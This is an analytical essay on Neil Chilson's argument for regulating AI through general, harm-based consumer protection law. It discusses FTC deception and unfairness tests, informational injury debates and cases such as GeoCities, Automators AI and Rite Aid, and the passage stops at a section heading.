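# Neil Chilson's harm-based, technology-neutral approach to regulating AI

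## Neil Chilson and the consumer protection law he starts from

Neil Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a US organisation that promotes emerging technologies. He argues that governments should deal with AI mainly through general laws against concrete harms, such as fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, rather than through rules that apply to a product because it counts as AI. In *The Integral Role of AI Tools in Modern Political Discourse*, Chilson (2023) told a Senate committee that AI rarely poses new problems and that existing laws and norms generally handle those that do arise.

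Chilson's approach comes from his years at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair business practices. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Neil Chilson*, a biography written soon after he left, he joined the office of Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner and later its acting chair, in January 2014 after practising telecommunications law. He advised her on nearly every major technology case and report of the period. In July 2017 he became the agency's acting chief technologist. In that role he studied the economics of privacy and convened a workshop on informational injury, meaning harm to a person from the misuse, exposure or poor protection of information about them.

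He has since worked in policy organisations. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson* lists the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together, both philanthropic bodies, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, where he worked to reduce barriers to innovation. He had moved to the Abundance Institute by the time he testified to the House in April 2025. He therefore writes as an advocate who spent several years working in the enforcement system he recommends.

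### The FTC and its two tests

Congress created the FTC in 1914. It has five seats, no more than three of which may go to one party, and its commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms. Representative Jerrold Nadler described that design in the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the record of the hearing at which Chilson testified, and accused the Trump administration of hobbling the agency. Alvaro Bedoya testified alongside Chilson. The record lists him as a former commissioner, but in Nadler's view he should still have been serving. The dispute matters here because a policy that works through enforcement depends on how well the agency can enforce it.

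The FTC's main consumer protection power is Section 5 of the FTC Act, printed in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code. Its core sentence outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business, along with unfair ways of competing. Section 5 exempts some businesses that other agencies regulate, including banks, airlines and common carriers. It doesn't list forbidden practices, so whether it covers a practice depends almost entirely on the meaning of "deceptive" and "unfair", each of which has its own test.

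The test for deception comes from a policy statement that the agency's chairman, James C. Miller III, sent as a letter to a House committee in October 1983. In it, the FTC (1983) reduced a long line of earlier decisions to a few common elements, though two commissioners dissented.

First, a seller must have made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that any customer was actually misled. An omission can qualify if a buyer needed the missing fact to avoid drawing a false conclusion from the rest.

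The commissioners then ask how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would have understood the message. They quoted a 1963 decision that used Danish pastry as an example. A few people may think that all of it comes from Denmark, but an American baker who advertised it under that name would not be liable for their mistake. The standard depends on the audience, so if a company markets a cure to terminally ill people, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group, which may be unusually open to exaggerated claims, would respond. The commissioners also look at an advertisement as a whole, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline.

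Finally, the misleading point has to be material, which means likely to affect what a consumer buys or does. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not advertise something it thought no customer cared about. Claims about safety, cost or whether the product works usually qualify as well.

The FTC does not have to show under this test that anyone lost money. In the commissioners' view, people who would have chosen differently without the deception have already been injured, and injury and materiality are "different names for the same concept." This is a fairly minimal notion of harm, and Chilson accepts it. In *When Considering Federal Privacy Legislation*, Chilson (2018) wanted liability in privacy law to depend on actual or likely injury, but he counted a material deception as an injury in itself.

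Unfairness is the more demanding test. It can apply to a company that has told no lies, which is probably why Congress limited it in 1994 with an amendment that bars the FTC from calling a practice unfair unless it meets three conditions.

- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

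Under the last condition, a practice can hurt people badly and still be lawful if it does more good than harm. The same amendment lets the commissioners consider established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for a decision.

### An invented case

Suppose a weather app shows every new user the line "We never sell your location", but the company behind it sells each user's daily movements to a data broker.

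The deception case is easy. The line is an express, false claim, and a reasonable user would take it at face value. The FTC would presume that the claim was material, and the presumption looks sound, since some users would surely have picked another app or switched off location access had they known the truth. A statement deep in the terms of service that the company "may share data with partners" would not help it much. The FTC could establish deception without showing what the broker did with the data.

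Under the unfairness test, the case depends almost entirely on what the broker did with the data. If a violent former partner bought the records and used them to find someone, the injury is physical and plainly substantial. If users only saw more umbrella advertisements, the FTC would struggle to show substantial injury, which is the first condition. The other two conditions are easier to meet. Users could not reasonably avoid a sale that the company had told them would never happen. The company could reply that selling data has the real benefit of keeping the app free, but it would have to explain why it could not have charged a fee or shown ordinary advertisements instead.

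If the company instead makes no promise and sells the data without telling users, the deception case rests on omission, and the question is whether a reasonable person would expect a weather app to sell a record of where they sleep. The case then has to rely mainly on unfairness, and the outcome depends heavily on which injuries the law recognises. These might include an exposed secret, a lasting fear of being followed and a higher risk of burglary, all of which are much harder to value in money than a stolen bank balance.

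### Case-by-case enforcement

Section 5 is worded generally and does not mention apps, location or data brokers, so the FTC applies it to the weather app by bringing a case against the company that makes it. Under the U.S. Code, if the commissioners have reason to believe that a company has broken the law and think a case would serve the public, they issue a complaint and set a hearing at least thirty days later. If they find a violation, they publish their findings and order the company to stop. The company has sixty days to ask a federal court of appeals to set the order aside. A company that breaks a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation.

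A legislature could instead require every app to show a separate consent screen before collecting location, delete the records after thirty days and file an annual report. A court would then ask whether the company had followed these steps. Chilson calls this kind of approach permissioned, because the innovator must get approval or follow a set process. He contrasts it with permissionless approaches, in which regulators judge a service by its actual or likely results. He objects that a prescribed process can penalize companies that caused no harm and fail to hold others liable for harm they caused. For example, an app that skipped the consent screen would break the law even if nobody was harmed, while an app that showed it might escape liability for real harm.

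In his 2018 paper, Chilson described the FTC's privacy work as a "common-law-like enforcement system". Judges build common law by applying general principles to one dispute after another, so that each decision guides the next and makes it a little clearer to the public what is allowed. By his count, the FTC had brought more than 500 privacy and data security cases, most of them under its power over unfair or deceptive practices. It supplemented these cases with guidance documents, reports and letters. Chilson acknowledged that the line between common law and legislation is not clean. Section 5 is itself a statute, legislators sometimes turn principles from decided cases into specific rules, and the US already has separate privacy statutes for health, financial and children's data.

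The FTC's first internet privacy case, in August 1998, had much in common with the weather app. GeoCities hosted personal home pages for more than 2 million members. People joined by filling in a form that marked questions about education, income, marital status, occupation and interests as optional. The FTC alleged that GeoCities had promised not to release these answers without permission, and that they had reached outside marketers anyway. It also alleged that GeoCities had claimed to run a children's club and contests itself, when outside "community leaders" ran them and kept the information they collected from the children.

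GeoCities settled without admitting a violation. Under the proposed order, it would post a clear privacy notice, offer members the chance to have their information deleted, train its staff, and get a parent's consent before collecting information from children aged 12 and under. A statute might contain similarly detailed duties, but these bound only one company. In a small example of the flexibility Chilson likes, the FTC left the method of obtaining parents' consent open to allow for later technology, and described one procedure that would count as compliance.

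The comparison with common law is weaker here, though. Chilson defines common law as the work of a judge or another neutral decision-maker. In an FTC administrative case, the commissioners who issue the complaint also decide it, and a court hearing an appeal must accept their findings of fact if evidence supports them. A settlement like GeoCities's involves no decision on the merits, so other companies learn what the FTC objects to but not whether a court would have agreed. Congress drew a similar distinction in the penalty provisions. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly copies a practice already held unlawful in someone else's case, but not if that case ended in a consent order.

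In *The Post-Chevron Case for More Case-by-Case* (2024), Chilson urged Congress to use the FTC's consumer protection work as a model in other fields. He was responding to a Supreme Court decision that ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. He addressed the criticisms that case-by-case enforcement leaves companies unsure of the law and can be arbitrary. In response, he would keep the general standard but add structural safeguards, closer oversight by Congress and robust review by the courts.

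### Technology-neutral law

A technology-neutral law applies the same standard to conduct or its results, whatever tool a person used. Whether the weather company read its users' locations from their phones or used a machine-learning model to infer them from browsing habits, it sold what it had promised not to sell, and the FTC would ask the same questions about the promise.

In his Senate testimony, Chilson presented the deception standard as his model of such a law. He argued that it stays useful as technology changes because the FTC "evaluates outcomes rather than methods." As evidence, he cited the GeoCities case and one the FTC filed twenty-five years later, in August 2023, against a group of companies most recently known as Automators AI.

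The companies sold people online shops on Amazon and Walmart and offered to run them for the buyers. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, they advertised monthly profit margins of 8 to 20 percent and claimed to use "AI machine learning" to maximise revenue. Almost no buyers earned the advertised income, and most lost everything they put in. After that business collapsed, its owners started again under the Automators name and sold coaching in how to use AI to run a shop. Consumers had invested $22 million by the time a federal court temporarily shut the scheme down, according to the FTC's summary of the case. The FTC eventually settled for a judgment of almost $21.8 million, part of which it suspended because the defendants could not pay. The settlement also permanently banned most of the defendants from selling such schemes.

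The pairing supports Chilson because the FTC needed neither an internet statute in 1998 nor an AI statute in 2023 to ask whether a seller had made a material claim likely to mislead a reasonable customer.

The 2023 case gives Chilson only limited support. The FTC did not rely on Section 5's general standard alone. It also charged violations of two narrower laws, the Business Opportunity Rule and the Consumer Review Fairness Act, as the National Law Review reported. Neither is about AI, so the case is still a fair example of technology-neutral enforcement, but it is a weaker example of what a broad standard can do by itself. AI also featured only in the sales pitch. The defendants lied about what their software could earn, and the legal analysis would have been much the same if they had credited the profits to something other than AI. When an AI system does the damage itself and nobody has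 made a false promise about it, the deception test is hard to apply. The FTC would have to prove unfairness, starting with a substantial injury.

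## What counts as harm: the FTC's work on informational injury

In September 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then the FTC's acting chair, gave a speech to communications lawyers titled *Painting the Privacy Landscape* (Ohlhausen, 2017). She reviewed the agency's past privacy cases instead of starting from a definition of privacy, and found five types of harm, which she called informational injuries. Her examples were mostly allegations from FTC complaints. She thanked Chilson for his "important contributions" to the speech.

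- Deception injures people by undermining their choices. The advertising company Turn kept tracking people online after they had taken the steps that it said would opt them out.
- Financial injury covers stolen money, but also lost time and products that stop being useful. Several data sellers passed on people's payment details when they knew, or should have known, that the buyer was a fraudster.
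- Health or safety injury can follow when the wrong person gets hold of a record. Accusearch sold illegally obtained phone records, and stalkers and abusive former spouses used them to harass people.
- Unwarranted intrusion includes spying on people at home. Franchisees of Aaron's, a rent-to-own chain, put software on rented computers that let staff take webcam pictures of customers in private situations.
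- Reputational injury comes from exposure. The drug company Eli Lilly disclosed an email list of more than six hundred people who used the antidepressant Prozac.

Ohlhausen said that some of these injuries alone would not make a practice illegal. For instance, the FTC had never brought an unfairness case over reputational injury alone. She added that the agency looks at how strongly the evidence links a practice to an injury, and that small injuries can matter if enough people suffer them.

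She ended by announcing a workshop for 12 December 2017. The FTC wanted to identify the different types of injury, find ways to measure them and estimate how likely they were, and learn how consumers and businesses weigh those risks when deciding whether to share information.

### Carl Consumer and the pharmacy

Chilson moderated one of the workshop's panels with Maneesha Mithal, an associate director in the FTC's privacy division. They asked five panellists to listen to a story and raise a hand when they heard an injury take place. Mithal told them to treat this as a policy question and leave Section 5 aside. The story, which Chilson read out, goes roughly as follows (FTC, 2017, transcript).

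1. A pharmacy tracks shoppers in its stores to find the best way to display greeting cards.
2. It starts to track aggregate interest in over-the-counter HIV tests.
3. It sells the aggregate information to market analysts.
4. A marketing company combines this with other data to estimate the probability that a particular person bought a card or an HIV test.
5. The company targets advertisements at identified people, including one Carl Consumer.
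6. It advertises HIV tests to Carl's friends and associates.
7. The advertisement mentions that Carl recently bought one.
8. A local insurer gets the information and raises Carl's rates.
9. Carl's employer sees an advertisement and fires him.

Three of the five panellists saw an injury at the greeting-card stage of the story. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist then at Carnegie Mellon University, described privacy as a boundary that people manage between themselves and others. If Carl didn't know that the store was tracking him, the store may have crossed that boundary. Acquisti agreed that Carl had lost no money at this point, but the tracking had raised his chance of a loss later. Carl could also be fired without any marketing company being involved, if the store tracked people on video, the video leaked and his boss saw it.

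Michelle De Mooy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked whether Carl expected the store to ping his phone, whether he had agreed to it and whether he got anything in return. She called the tracking a violation of privacy, though not a physical injury. She also gave the word "aggregate" little weight, because Carl would still be fairly exposed if only three people bought an HIV test.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, counted people as harmed if someone's conduct left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. He thought every step in the story met this definition.

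James Cooper, of George Mason University, saw no injury while the data stayed aggregated, because nobody had learned anything about Carl. He hesitantly raised his hand to indicate an injury when the marketing company estimated what Carl himself had bought. The targeted advertisements troubled him less, but he called naming Carl to his friends "clearly a privacy harm". He put the insurer and the employer in a different category, because they were third parties acting on true information. He reasoned that Carl pays more but the insurer can price its policies more accurately, and that if society objects to firing people over HIV, it can ban that directly.

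Geoffrey Manne, of the International Center for Law and Economics, saw no injury at least until the advertisement named Carl. Before that point, he thought, his colleagues were labeling relationships that involve information as injuries, without evidence that most people mind them. He thought even naming Carl might do more good than harm if it led Carl's sexual partners to get tested.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether a risk of injury is itself an injury. Manne said it is not. A drugstore that serves one more customer slightly raises the chance that somebody gets hurt there, he argued, but nobody thinks it has harmed that customer. Ohm replied that this made no sense to him, because a person put at risk by someone else's negligence is already worse off. He said that medical malpractice law recognises this.

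A second story, about a company that stores Social Security numbers, split the panel along similar lines. Acquisti and Ohm saw an injury when a researcher found a security flaw that no intruder had yet used. De Mooy saw a violation once someone had broken in. Cooper saw harm only once the numbers turned up on the dark web, and Manne only once criminals used them for fraud. Even then, Manne wanted to know whether the numbers had already been on sale before the breach.

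The FTC's staff published a summary in October 2018 that settled little of this. infoDOCKET's *FTC Releases Staff Perspective Report on Examining Informational Injuries* (2018) reproduces the announcement, whose examples of harm include medical identity theft, doxing (deliberately releasing someone's private information) and lost trust. Hogan Lovells' *FTC Release Staff Recap of Informational Injury Workshop* describes a "robust debate" over when government should step in. Some participants suggested first considering how sensitive the data is, how a company will use it and whether it identifies anyone. The staff recorded both positions on risk. Participants agreed that the subject needed more research.

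### Chilson's own test

As moderator, Chilson did not say where he would have raised his own hand. He published his view of injury in December 2018, in a paper on federal privacy legislation.

Chilson starts from two kinds of limits on what one person can know about another and do with that knowledge. A closed door or a long distance stops people from perceiving something at all, while manners, a contract or a law may restrict what they do with what they perceive. In his account, privacy debates tend to begin when technology weakens the first kind of limit and people ask for more of the second. Portable cameras started such a debate in the late 1800s. The law changed somewhat in response, but people also learned what to expect from photographers and developed manners about where to take pictures. Many people once saw caller ID as an invasion of privacy, but people now use it to protect their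 privacy by screening calls.

The internet has few natural barriers of the first kind. Encryption works much like window blinds, but Chilson compares using an online service to inviting a guest into the house, who can see inside despite the blinds. So he accepts that some restrictions on use are necessary. He also sees a drawback, because every privacy law limits what someone may do with information they hold, and many useful inventions depend on information moving more freely.

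This is why he prefers permissionless approaches, which judge a service by its results. He ranks the tools from most to least permissionless: technological change, social norms, private contracts, informal guidance, common law and legislation. The ranking is rough, as he says, because some statutes, including Section 5, leave much more room than others.

Chilson mainly recommends that liability require actual or likely injury to consumers. He defines injury mainly as financial or physical harm, or a "quantifiable increased risk of harm", and might add extreme mental duress that leads to tangible harm. He also counts material deception. He would regulate harmful uses of data but generally not its collection, because "collection itself, unless done deceptively, does not harm consumers."

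Several of his other recommendations follow from this one. He opposes writing the FTC's recommended practices into law, since a company could then break the law by collecting more data than it needed even if its customers benefited. He rejects the idea that people own all data about themselves, citing among other examples a shopper's path through a store, which the shopper and the store produce together. He also opposes giving the FTC broad power to write privacy rules because he sees such rulemaking as legislation with less political accountability, though he would allow narrow rules that define substantial injury or sensitive information. Chilson kept these positions in the version of the paper that the Pepperdine Law Review published in 2020.

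### Applying the test to Carl

Chilson's paper does not discuss Carl, so the answers here are inferences from his test, and he might dispute some of them.

Neither the tracking for greeting cards nor collecting and selling aggregate figures about HIV tests would count as an injury. That would change if the pharmacy had lied. In 2015 the FTC settled a case with Nomi Technologies, which tracked shoppers through their phones. Lammi and Andrews (2017) write in *Comments in Advance of FTC Public Workshop on Informational Injury* that Nomi's privacy policy promised people could opt out inside the stores, but the stores offered no way to do so. Ohlhausen dissented because her colleagues had presumed, without evidence, that the promise mattered to shoppers. If Carl's pharmacy had made the same promise, Chilson's test would also depend on whether the promise was material to customers.

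The estimate of what Carl bought is a harder case. Chilson worries about sensitive conclusions that companies draw from ordinary data, but only when someone uses them to a person's detriment. Showing Carl an advertisement probably doesn't meet that condition. Advertising to his friends without naming him makes it more likely that one of them will guess what he bought, and the FTC would have to quantify that likelihood.

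The test gives its oddest result when the advertisement names Carl. Most people would say that the company has wronged him at that moment, and even Cooper, who was sceptical about much of the story, agreed. But Carl has lost no money and suffered no physical injury. Unless his distress is extreme and leads to something tangible, the FTC would have to base its case on a likely financial loss rather than on the exposure of his HIV test, arguing that insurers and employers might see the advertisement. It could well win, and it would not have to wait for Carl to lose his job.

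The higher insurance rate and the lost job are plain financial injuries. The FTC would then have to decide whether to pursue the marketing company, the insurer or the employer, and weigh the benefits Cooper mentioned under the unfairness test.

### Harms that are hard to measure

Chilson argues against widening the definition of injury to include harms that nobody can quantify. He writes that critics who want to do this concede that nobody could tell whether their approach leaves people better off overall, while it is certain to impose costs on businesses and their customers.

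Acquisti and Ohm had raised objections a year earlier that apply to this argument. Acquisti agreed that the harms are extremely hard to measure, but he thought the difficulty came from the nature of the harms and was no reason to ignore them. Some are tiny and constant, like the fraction of a second that tracking adds each time a web page loads. Others are rare and catastrophic, or appear a year after a breach, when no economist can prove where the data came from. He also argued that doing nothing is not neutral, because a decision not to protect privacy makes some people better off and others worse off, just as a privacy law does. He suggested holding another workshop that reversed the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show they could not do the same business with less intrusion. Ohm wanted the FTC to stay empirical and rigorous, but to draw on other social sciences and legal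 scholarship as well as economics.

I think these objections do real damage to Chilson's argument as he states it.

Chilson's demand for numbers applies to benefits as well as harms, but he gives a good deal of weight to the value of services that companies have yet to invent, which nobody can quantify. He also counts a material deception as an injury without requiring a measured loss. Some harms seem clear without a figure, and few people would ask for one before calling the Aaron's webcam pictures harmful. Chilson could probably treat that case as deception, since the software was secret, but the secrecy was only part of what was wrong.

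His argument still raises a valid concern about limits. Manne pointed out that reducing injuries to zero would cost more than anyone is willing to pay, so a regulator needs some idea of the right level. If an agency treats every unwelcome use of data as an injury and measures none of them, it will have trouble telling when it has gone too far. That is a good reason to demand evidence that a harm is real and serious, but a weaker reason to exclude every harm without a dollar value.

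On risk, Chilson stands between Manne and Ohm, because he accepts increased risk as a harm if someone can quantify it. Cooper wasn't sure whether the relative or the overall risk should count, which is a problem for Chilson's position too. Suppose a company's poor security raises each customer's chance of suffering fraud from 1 percent to 3 percent. The risk has tripled, but 97 percent of customers will still avoid fraud. With a million customers and an average loss of $200, the company has caused an expected 20,000 extra frauds and $4 million in losses, or $4 per customer. Whether that harm is substantial depends on whether the FTC looks at the tripled risk, the total losses or the loss per customer. Ohm warned against relying only on a comparison with normal practice, since the FTC would then lose its power to act just as everyone's security got worse.

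Lammi and Andrews, of the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise law firm and policy centre, had the opposite complaint. They thought the phrase "informational injury" was already too loose, because it suggested that merely collecting or revealing information hurts people. They pointed to the FTC's case against D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras. A federal court dismissed the unfairness charges on the day of Ohlhausen's speech because the FTC had not alleged any lost money or actual exposure of sensitive data, but the deception charges survived. Lammi and Andrews wanted the FTC to consider substantial injury before bringing deception cases as well, which would make their standard stricter than Chilson's.

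### The FTC returns to the question in 2026

On 26 February 2026, the FTC held another workshop on measuring injuries and benefits. According to Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Renewed Focus on Quantifying Privacy Harms and Benefits* (2026), chairman Andrew Ferguson asked how to value personal data, how to identify harm when people don't know what companies do with their data, and how to make decisions that would survive in court. In his *Closing Remarks for the Federal Trade Commission's Workshop on Injuries & Benefits* (2026), Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, called for empirical evidence of both injuries and benefits, a position close to Chilson's.

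Researchers produced more estimates after 2017, but these vary widely. The FTC's *Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data Driven Economy Presentation Slides* include experiments by Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and his colleagues. When they asked people what they would accept for their social media data, the median answer was $750, and a quarter wanted more than $10,000. In a separate study of data brokers, 40 percent of Americans would pay to keep their data private for a year, and they would pay $25 on average. These are different questions about different data, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a regulator could reach very different conclusions depending on which it used.

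Daniel Wood, an FTC economist speaking for himself, showed that averages can also mislead. He imagined a free service that promises not to share data and then sells it. Suppose everyone would want $10 to accept the sale, and the value users place on the service is spread evenly from nothing to $40. A quarter of them value it at less than $10 and would have stayed away if they had known. They lose $5 each on average, or $1.25 across all users. Now suppose half the users would want $20 and the rest don't care. The average is still $10, but the loss doubles to $2.50 per user. So the FTC can estimate the injury from a broken privacy promise, but it will get the wrong answer if it assumes everyone cares equally.

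Benefits were often easier to count. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that devices that monitor driving for insurers could cut fatal accidents by 30 percent, saving 1,200 lives a year in California, where the law restricts such devices. His figure assumes that the improvement would extend to the whole state, although much of the evidence comes from drivers who chose to be monitored. Even so, it gives a regulator a concrete benefit to weigh against an unquantified loss of privacy. Acquisti, by then at MIT, called this imbalance the central problem for policymakers, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC's “Measuring Consumer Injuries and Benefits” Workshop* (2026).

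Two advocacy groups, Open Technology Institute and EPIC, wanted the FTC to widen its idea of injury. Their *On Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy* (2026) lists loss of control, emotional distress, discrimination and chilled speech among the harms the agency should count. The groups argued that many privacy harms are delayed, uncertain and spread across many people, so an agency that looks for immediate financial loss will give them almost no weight. They also pointed out that the FTC said in 1980 that "speculative" and emotional harms would not usually make a practice unfair, but Congress left that restriction out when it later wrote the unfairness test into the statute.

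The groups agree with Chilson that the FTC should look at the consequences of using data rather than labels or categories of data, but they disagree with him about which consequences count and how much proof the FTC needs. They welcomed the FTC's case against Kochava over the sale of precise location data as recognition that a practice can injure people by creating a serious and foreseeable risk before anyone misuses the data. Chilson's test could reach such a case too, but the FTC would have to show how much the sale had increased the risk. Kelley Drye's lawyers noted that the FTC still brings unfairness cases over data security where it cannot measure the injury precisely, so its practice remains somewhat broader than the test Chilson proposed.

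## Why Chilson prefers general law to AI-specific rules

Chilson's account of injury does not rule out a separate statute for AI, but he opposes one for three main reasons. He argues that nobody can say exactly what counts as AI, that existing law already covers most harmful uses of software, and that a general standard applied case by case works better for new technology than detailed rules do.

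### The trouble with defining AI

An AI-specific rule has to define AI so that companies know whether the rule applies to them. In his Senate testimony of September 2023, Chilson said that experts have argued about the term for decades. He quoted John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term, as saying that once an AI algorithm works, "we stop calling it AI."

Chilson then described how a campaign might make a digital political advertisement.

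1. Sarah, an account manager, asks ChatGPT for ten versions of her idea. She edits the script in Microsoft Word, which predicts her next words, and uses Google Translate to produce Spanish and Hmong versions.
2. Her team searches a library of stock photos that software has tagged. Their own camera finds faces, keeps them in focus and steadies the video.
3. The editors remove traffic noise, replace overhead power lines with blue sky and erase bystanders who wandered into the shot.
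4. A service called HeyGen makes a Hindi version in which the actors appear to speak the language.
5. Advertising algorithms choose who sees the result and test different versions on them.

One bill before the Senate would have required a disclaimer on political advertisements containing images or video made even partly with generative AI. Chilson argued that lawyers could rarely be sure an advertisement contained no such material, so every campaign would add the disclaimer to be safe. Viewers would then learn nothing from it about whether an advertisement was true, and it would take up space in short online advertisements. A second bill would have treated an AI-edited advertisement as deceptive if it gave a fundamentally different impression from the original footage, even if its message was accurate. Campaigns could have avoided that bill by paying for expensive hand-editing, which Chilson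 thought would favour incumbents.

This is a good argument against both bills, but it doesn't rule out narrower ones. Replacing a power line with sky is plainly different from inventing a clip of an opponent, and Chilson's testimony includes a Google rule that separates them. Google requires political advertisers to disclose synthetic content that inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events, but exempts edits that don't matter to the ad's claims. Congress could try similar wording, though the First Amendment limits Congress and not Google. Chilson's question about why the second bill should cover only AI tools is harder to answer, because if faked footage misleads voters, it presumably does so whether or not it was made with AI.

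Chilson also conceded that the FTC's deception standard, his model of technology-neutral law, would be unconstitutional if the government applied it to political advertising. That leaves mainly defamation law and private norms, such as Google's, to address deceptive political ads. As evidence that defamation law can be costly to liars, he cited Fox News's $787 million settlement with the voting-machine company Dominion and verdicts of about $1.5 billion against the broadcaster Alex Jones.

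But Fox settled in April 2023, more than two years after the election at issue. Defamation also concerns damage to somebody's reputation, so a fake video that flatters a candidate may defame nobody. Part of Chilson's answer was that the threat is small. He argued that people who want to deceive voters can already write a false text message, and that their harder task is getting it to enough people, which generative AI does little to make easier.

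### No "Federal Computer Agency"

Six months later, in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) told a House subcommittee that the US has no "Federal Computer Agency" to regulate software. It relies on broad laws against fraud, unfair practices, unsafe products and violations of civil rights. People who suffer other harms can sue under tort law, which covers negligence and defective products. Chilson thought this arrangement was appropriate because no single agency could know enough about everything software does.

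Chilson's approach includes more prior approval than the word "permissionless" suggests. His examples of industries that the US regulates separately are medical devices and aviation, where companies often need a regulator's permission before selling a product. He seems content with this where the product is dangerous, but he objects to rules that apply because a product contains AI.

Chilson was testifying against President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which ran to almost 20,000 words. He counted 136 deliverables in it, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. The order took its definition of AI from a 2020 statute on government spending, where a vague definition had done little damage because software companies could ignore it. Under the order, federal agencies would use the same definition to write guidance and rules. Chilson read it as covering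 search engines, insurance models and video game characters, and likely even financial software from the 1980s. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Most of the agencies' response would have been voluntary guidance, but Chilson warned companies not to ignore it. If a company says it follows a set of best practices and doesn't, the FTC can bring a deception case. Even if a company never mentioned the practices, the FTC can cite them after a data breach as evidence that the company's security was unfair. A court hearing a negligence claim might adopt a government testing standard as the level of care it expects from everyone.

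This describes fairly well how guidance turns into duties, but it is awkward for Chilson because the duties arise through Section 5 and tort law, the general laws he prefers. A case-by-case system can therefore produce its own process rules, which may be harder to find than rules in a statute. He could reply that the FTC must still prove injury in an unfairness case, whereas a company can break a process statute without hurting anyone. That requirement protects a company willing to fight the case, but a company that settles gets no ruling on whether the injury was real.

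Chilson does want the government to learn more about AI. He recommended a permanent centre of technical expertise, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to advise agencies that already regulate particular fields.

### Building rules from cases

*The Post-Chevron Case for More Case-by-Case* applies this preference to federal regulation in general. Now that the Chevron doctrine no longer protects agencies' readings of unclear statutes, Chilson wants Congress to rely more on laws that agencies enforce case by case. Congress would state its intent more clearly, and agencies would keep some flexibility in applying it.

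The FTC is a sensible model for this purpose. According to an article in ProMarket, agencies won almost 95 percent of the time when appeals courts found a statute ambiguous and deferred to them under the Chevron doctrine. But the FTC rarely relied on Chevron, because Section 5 clearly bans unfair and deceptive practices and lets the agency bring cases against them, so it had less to lose when the doctrine ended.

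Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a broader historical case for the same preference. He argues that people admire a new technology, then fear it, then demand laws against it, and that agencies struggle to update the resulting rules because rulemaking is slow. Courts can apply the law of fraud, contract and negligence without having to predict what companies will invent. But he also warns that agencies frustrated by slow rulemaking turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and less accountable. The FTC's mixture of settlements and guidance has some of the same faults.

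Two former FTC leaders have criticised reliance on individual cases, though both were discussing antitrust. Chopra (2018), then a commissioner, complained that businesses and the public have to piece the law together from scattered rulings on unusual facts. Merrill (2022), in *Antitrust Rulemaking*, quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under Biden, making a similar complaint about ambiguity. Khan added that case-by-case enforcement drains the agency's resources and gives the public no real chance to take part. Her point about resources also applies to consumer protection, but scattered rulings are less of a problem there because only the FTC can sue under Section 5, whereas private plaintiffs also bring antitrust cases.

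Chilson proposes closer oversight by Congress and the courts, which could restrain an agency that goes too far. But this oversight does less for a company that wants to know today whether it can launch a product, and courts can only review cases that somebody brings. Two FTC cases about AI show why these limits matter.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. According to the FTC, the company built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them low-quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches, sometimes pairing a shopper with a suspect from thousands of miles away. Staff acted on these false alerts by following customers, searching them, ordering them to leave,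 calling the police or accusing them in front of their families. False matches were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested or asked about the system's accuracy before using it, and had not tracked the rate of false matches afterwards. In December 2023, the FTC announced a settlement that barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

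Rite Aid supports Chilson's argument in a way that GeoCities and Automators did not, because the FTC's complaint about facial recognition did not depend on a false promise. The harm came from using a bad system carelessly, and the general ban on unfair practices covered it. Rinehart (2025), in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, cites the case as proof that existing law handles algorithmic discrimination. He would have states fill any gaps in their general statutes and otherwise wait, because they can still act later with better information. Rinehart slightly overstates what the case proves, since the FTC described racial disparities but charged Rite Aid with unfairness rather than with breaking a civil rights law.

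The injuries also fit Chilson's definition imperfectly. A search or a confrontation with the police might count as physical harm. A false accusation in front of a customer's children is mainly humiliating, and it would be hard to count under his 2018 test unless the distress was extreme and led to something tangible.

The bigger problem is that customers had little chance of discovering what had happened. Rite Aid did not tell them about the system. The complaint, as quoted in Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, alleges that the company instructed staff not to reveal it to consumers or the media. A man ordered out of a store would have known somebody had accused him, but probably not that software had picked him out. He could not have found out the false-match rate either, because Rite Aid wasn't recording one. The FTC brought its case more than three years after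 the company stopped using the system, when Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy proceedings.

The settlement requires Rite Aid to tell people when it adds them to any such database and when it acts against them because of a match. If a statute had required this of every retailer in 2012, some customers would probably have complained much sooner. Chilson could object that such a law would also burden shops whose systems are accurate and harm nobody. That burden is real, but giving a short notice seems a modest one compared with eight years of secret errors.

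### Rytr's review writer

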